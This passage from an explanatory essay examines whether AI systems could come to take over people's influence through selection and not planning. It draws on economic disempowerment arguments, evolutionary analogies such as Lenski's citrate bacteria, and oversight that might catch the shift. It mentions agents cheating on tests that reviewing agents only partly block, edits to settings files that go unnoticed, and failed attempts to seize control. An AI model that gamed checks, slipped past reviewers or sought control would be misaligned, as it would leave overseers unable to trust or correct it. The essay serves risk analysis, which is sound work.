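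Managers plan, so individual firms are not goal-free. But nobody needs to aim for the overall result, in which people lose their influence. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, people would lose bargaining power as workers and, unless governments redistributed income, spending power as consumers. No firm would need to discover a new tactic for this to happen. As with the bands of antibiotic, each step would be beneficial by itself, and only the combined result would be new.

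Kulveit and colleagues support this mainly with economic reasoning and history, and nobody has yet observed the future they describe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. That assumption matters because selection needs a continuing supply of trials. If the disruption to jobs and governments also interrupted investment in AI, the process might slow before it got very far.

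### Would people notice in time?

A defender of the claim can accept most of this and reply that a planner might take a new opening on its first attempt, while a population without goals has to find it by trial and error. That process is slow and leaves evidence, so people can watch it and intervene. Hobson's traffic lights, for instance, would cause some obvious crashes before they found an opening.

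The reply is strongest when an opportunity comes only once or when failure is easy to notice. The reversal at the end of Christiano's story, for example, happens only once, so selection could not have favoured behaviour for succeeding in it. Smaller crises could select for the same behaviour only if it succeeded in them too. And if a failed attempt to seize control gets a system switched off, selection works against every step that leads to such an attempt.

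But people can learn from failures only if they recognise what the failures have in common, and most unsuccessful variations don't look like failed attempts at anything. The bacteria that couldn't use citrate were ordinary bacteria. An assistant that edits a harmless settings file looks slightly buggy, and nobody would count the edit as a near miss.

Even when selection finds a new opening, people can fail to recognise it. Citrate users existed in Lenski's experiment by generation 31,500, but the liquid did not become noticeably cloudier until about generation 33,127, some eight months of daily transfers later. When a member of the group noticed this in January 2003, tests found no clear sign of contamination. The group still assumed that foreign bacteria had got in, because that had been the cause every time before, and discarded the population. In March they restarted it from the sample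 frozen at generation 33,000, which already contained citrate users, and within three weeks the liquid was cloudy again. Developers who go back to an earlier version of a model could likewise bring back a behaviour if that version already had it and nobody had tested for it.

The time available also depends on how quickly agents copy each other and how well someone checks their work. Hu and colleagues found that a separate reviewing agent blocked most hacked programs, though reviewers also rejected some honest ones. In the example where R was 1.25, a reviewer that stopped half the hacked programs and accepted every honest one would bring R down to about 0.6, so cheating would die out. If it also rejected half the honest programs, R would return to 1.25, because the agents would again have few honest solutions to copy. Most of the reviewing agents let more cheating through when they could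 see that a program had passed its tests.

People who notice a problem also have to be able to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which profit from replacing people will also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have responded. Rapid economic growth could hide the change for a long time, since people might be getting richer while their share of influence shrank. Lenski's group could do without one population for eight weeks and then restart it from the freezer, but a company that had handed its purchasing, hiring and customer service to AI systems might not survive that long without them.
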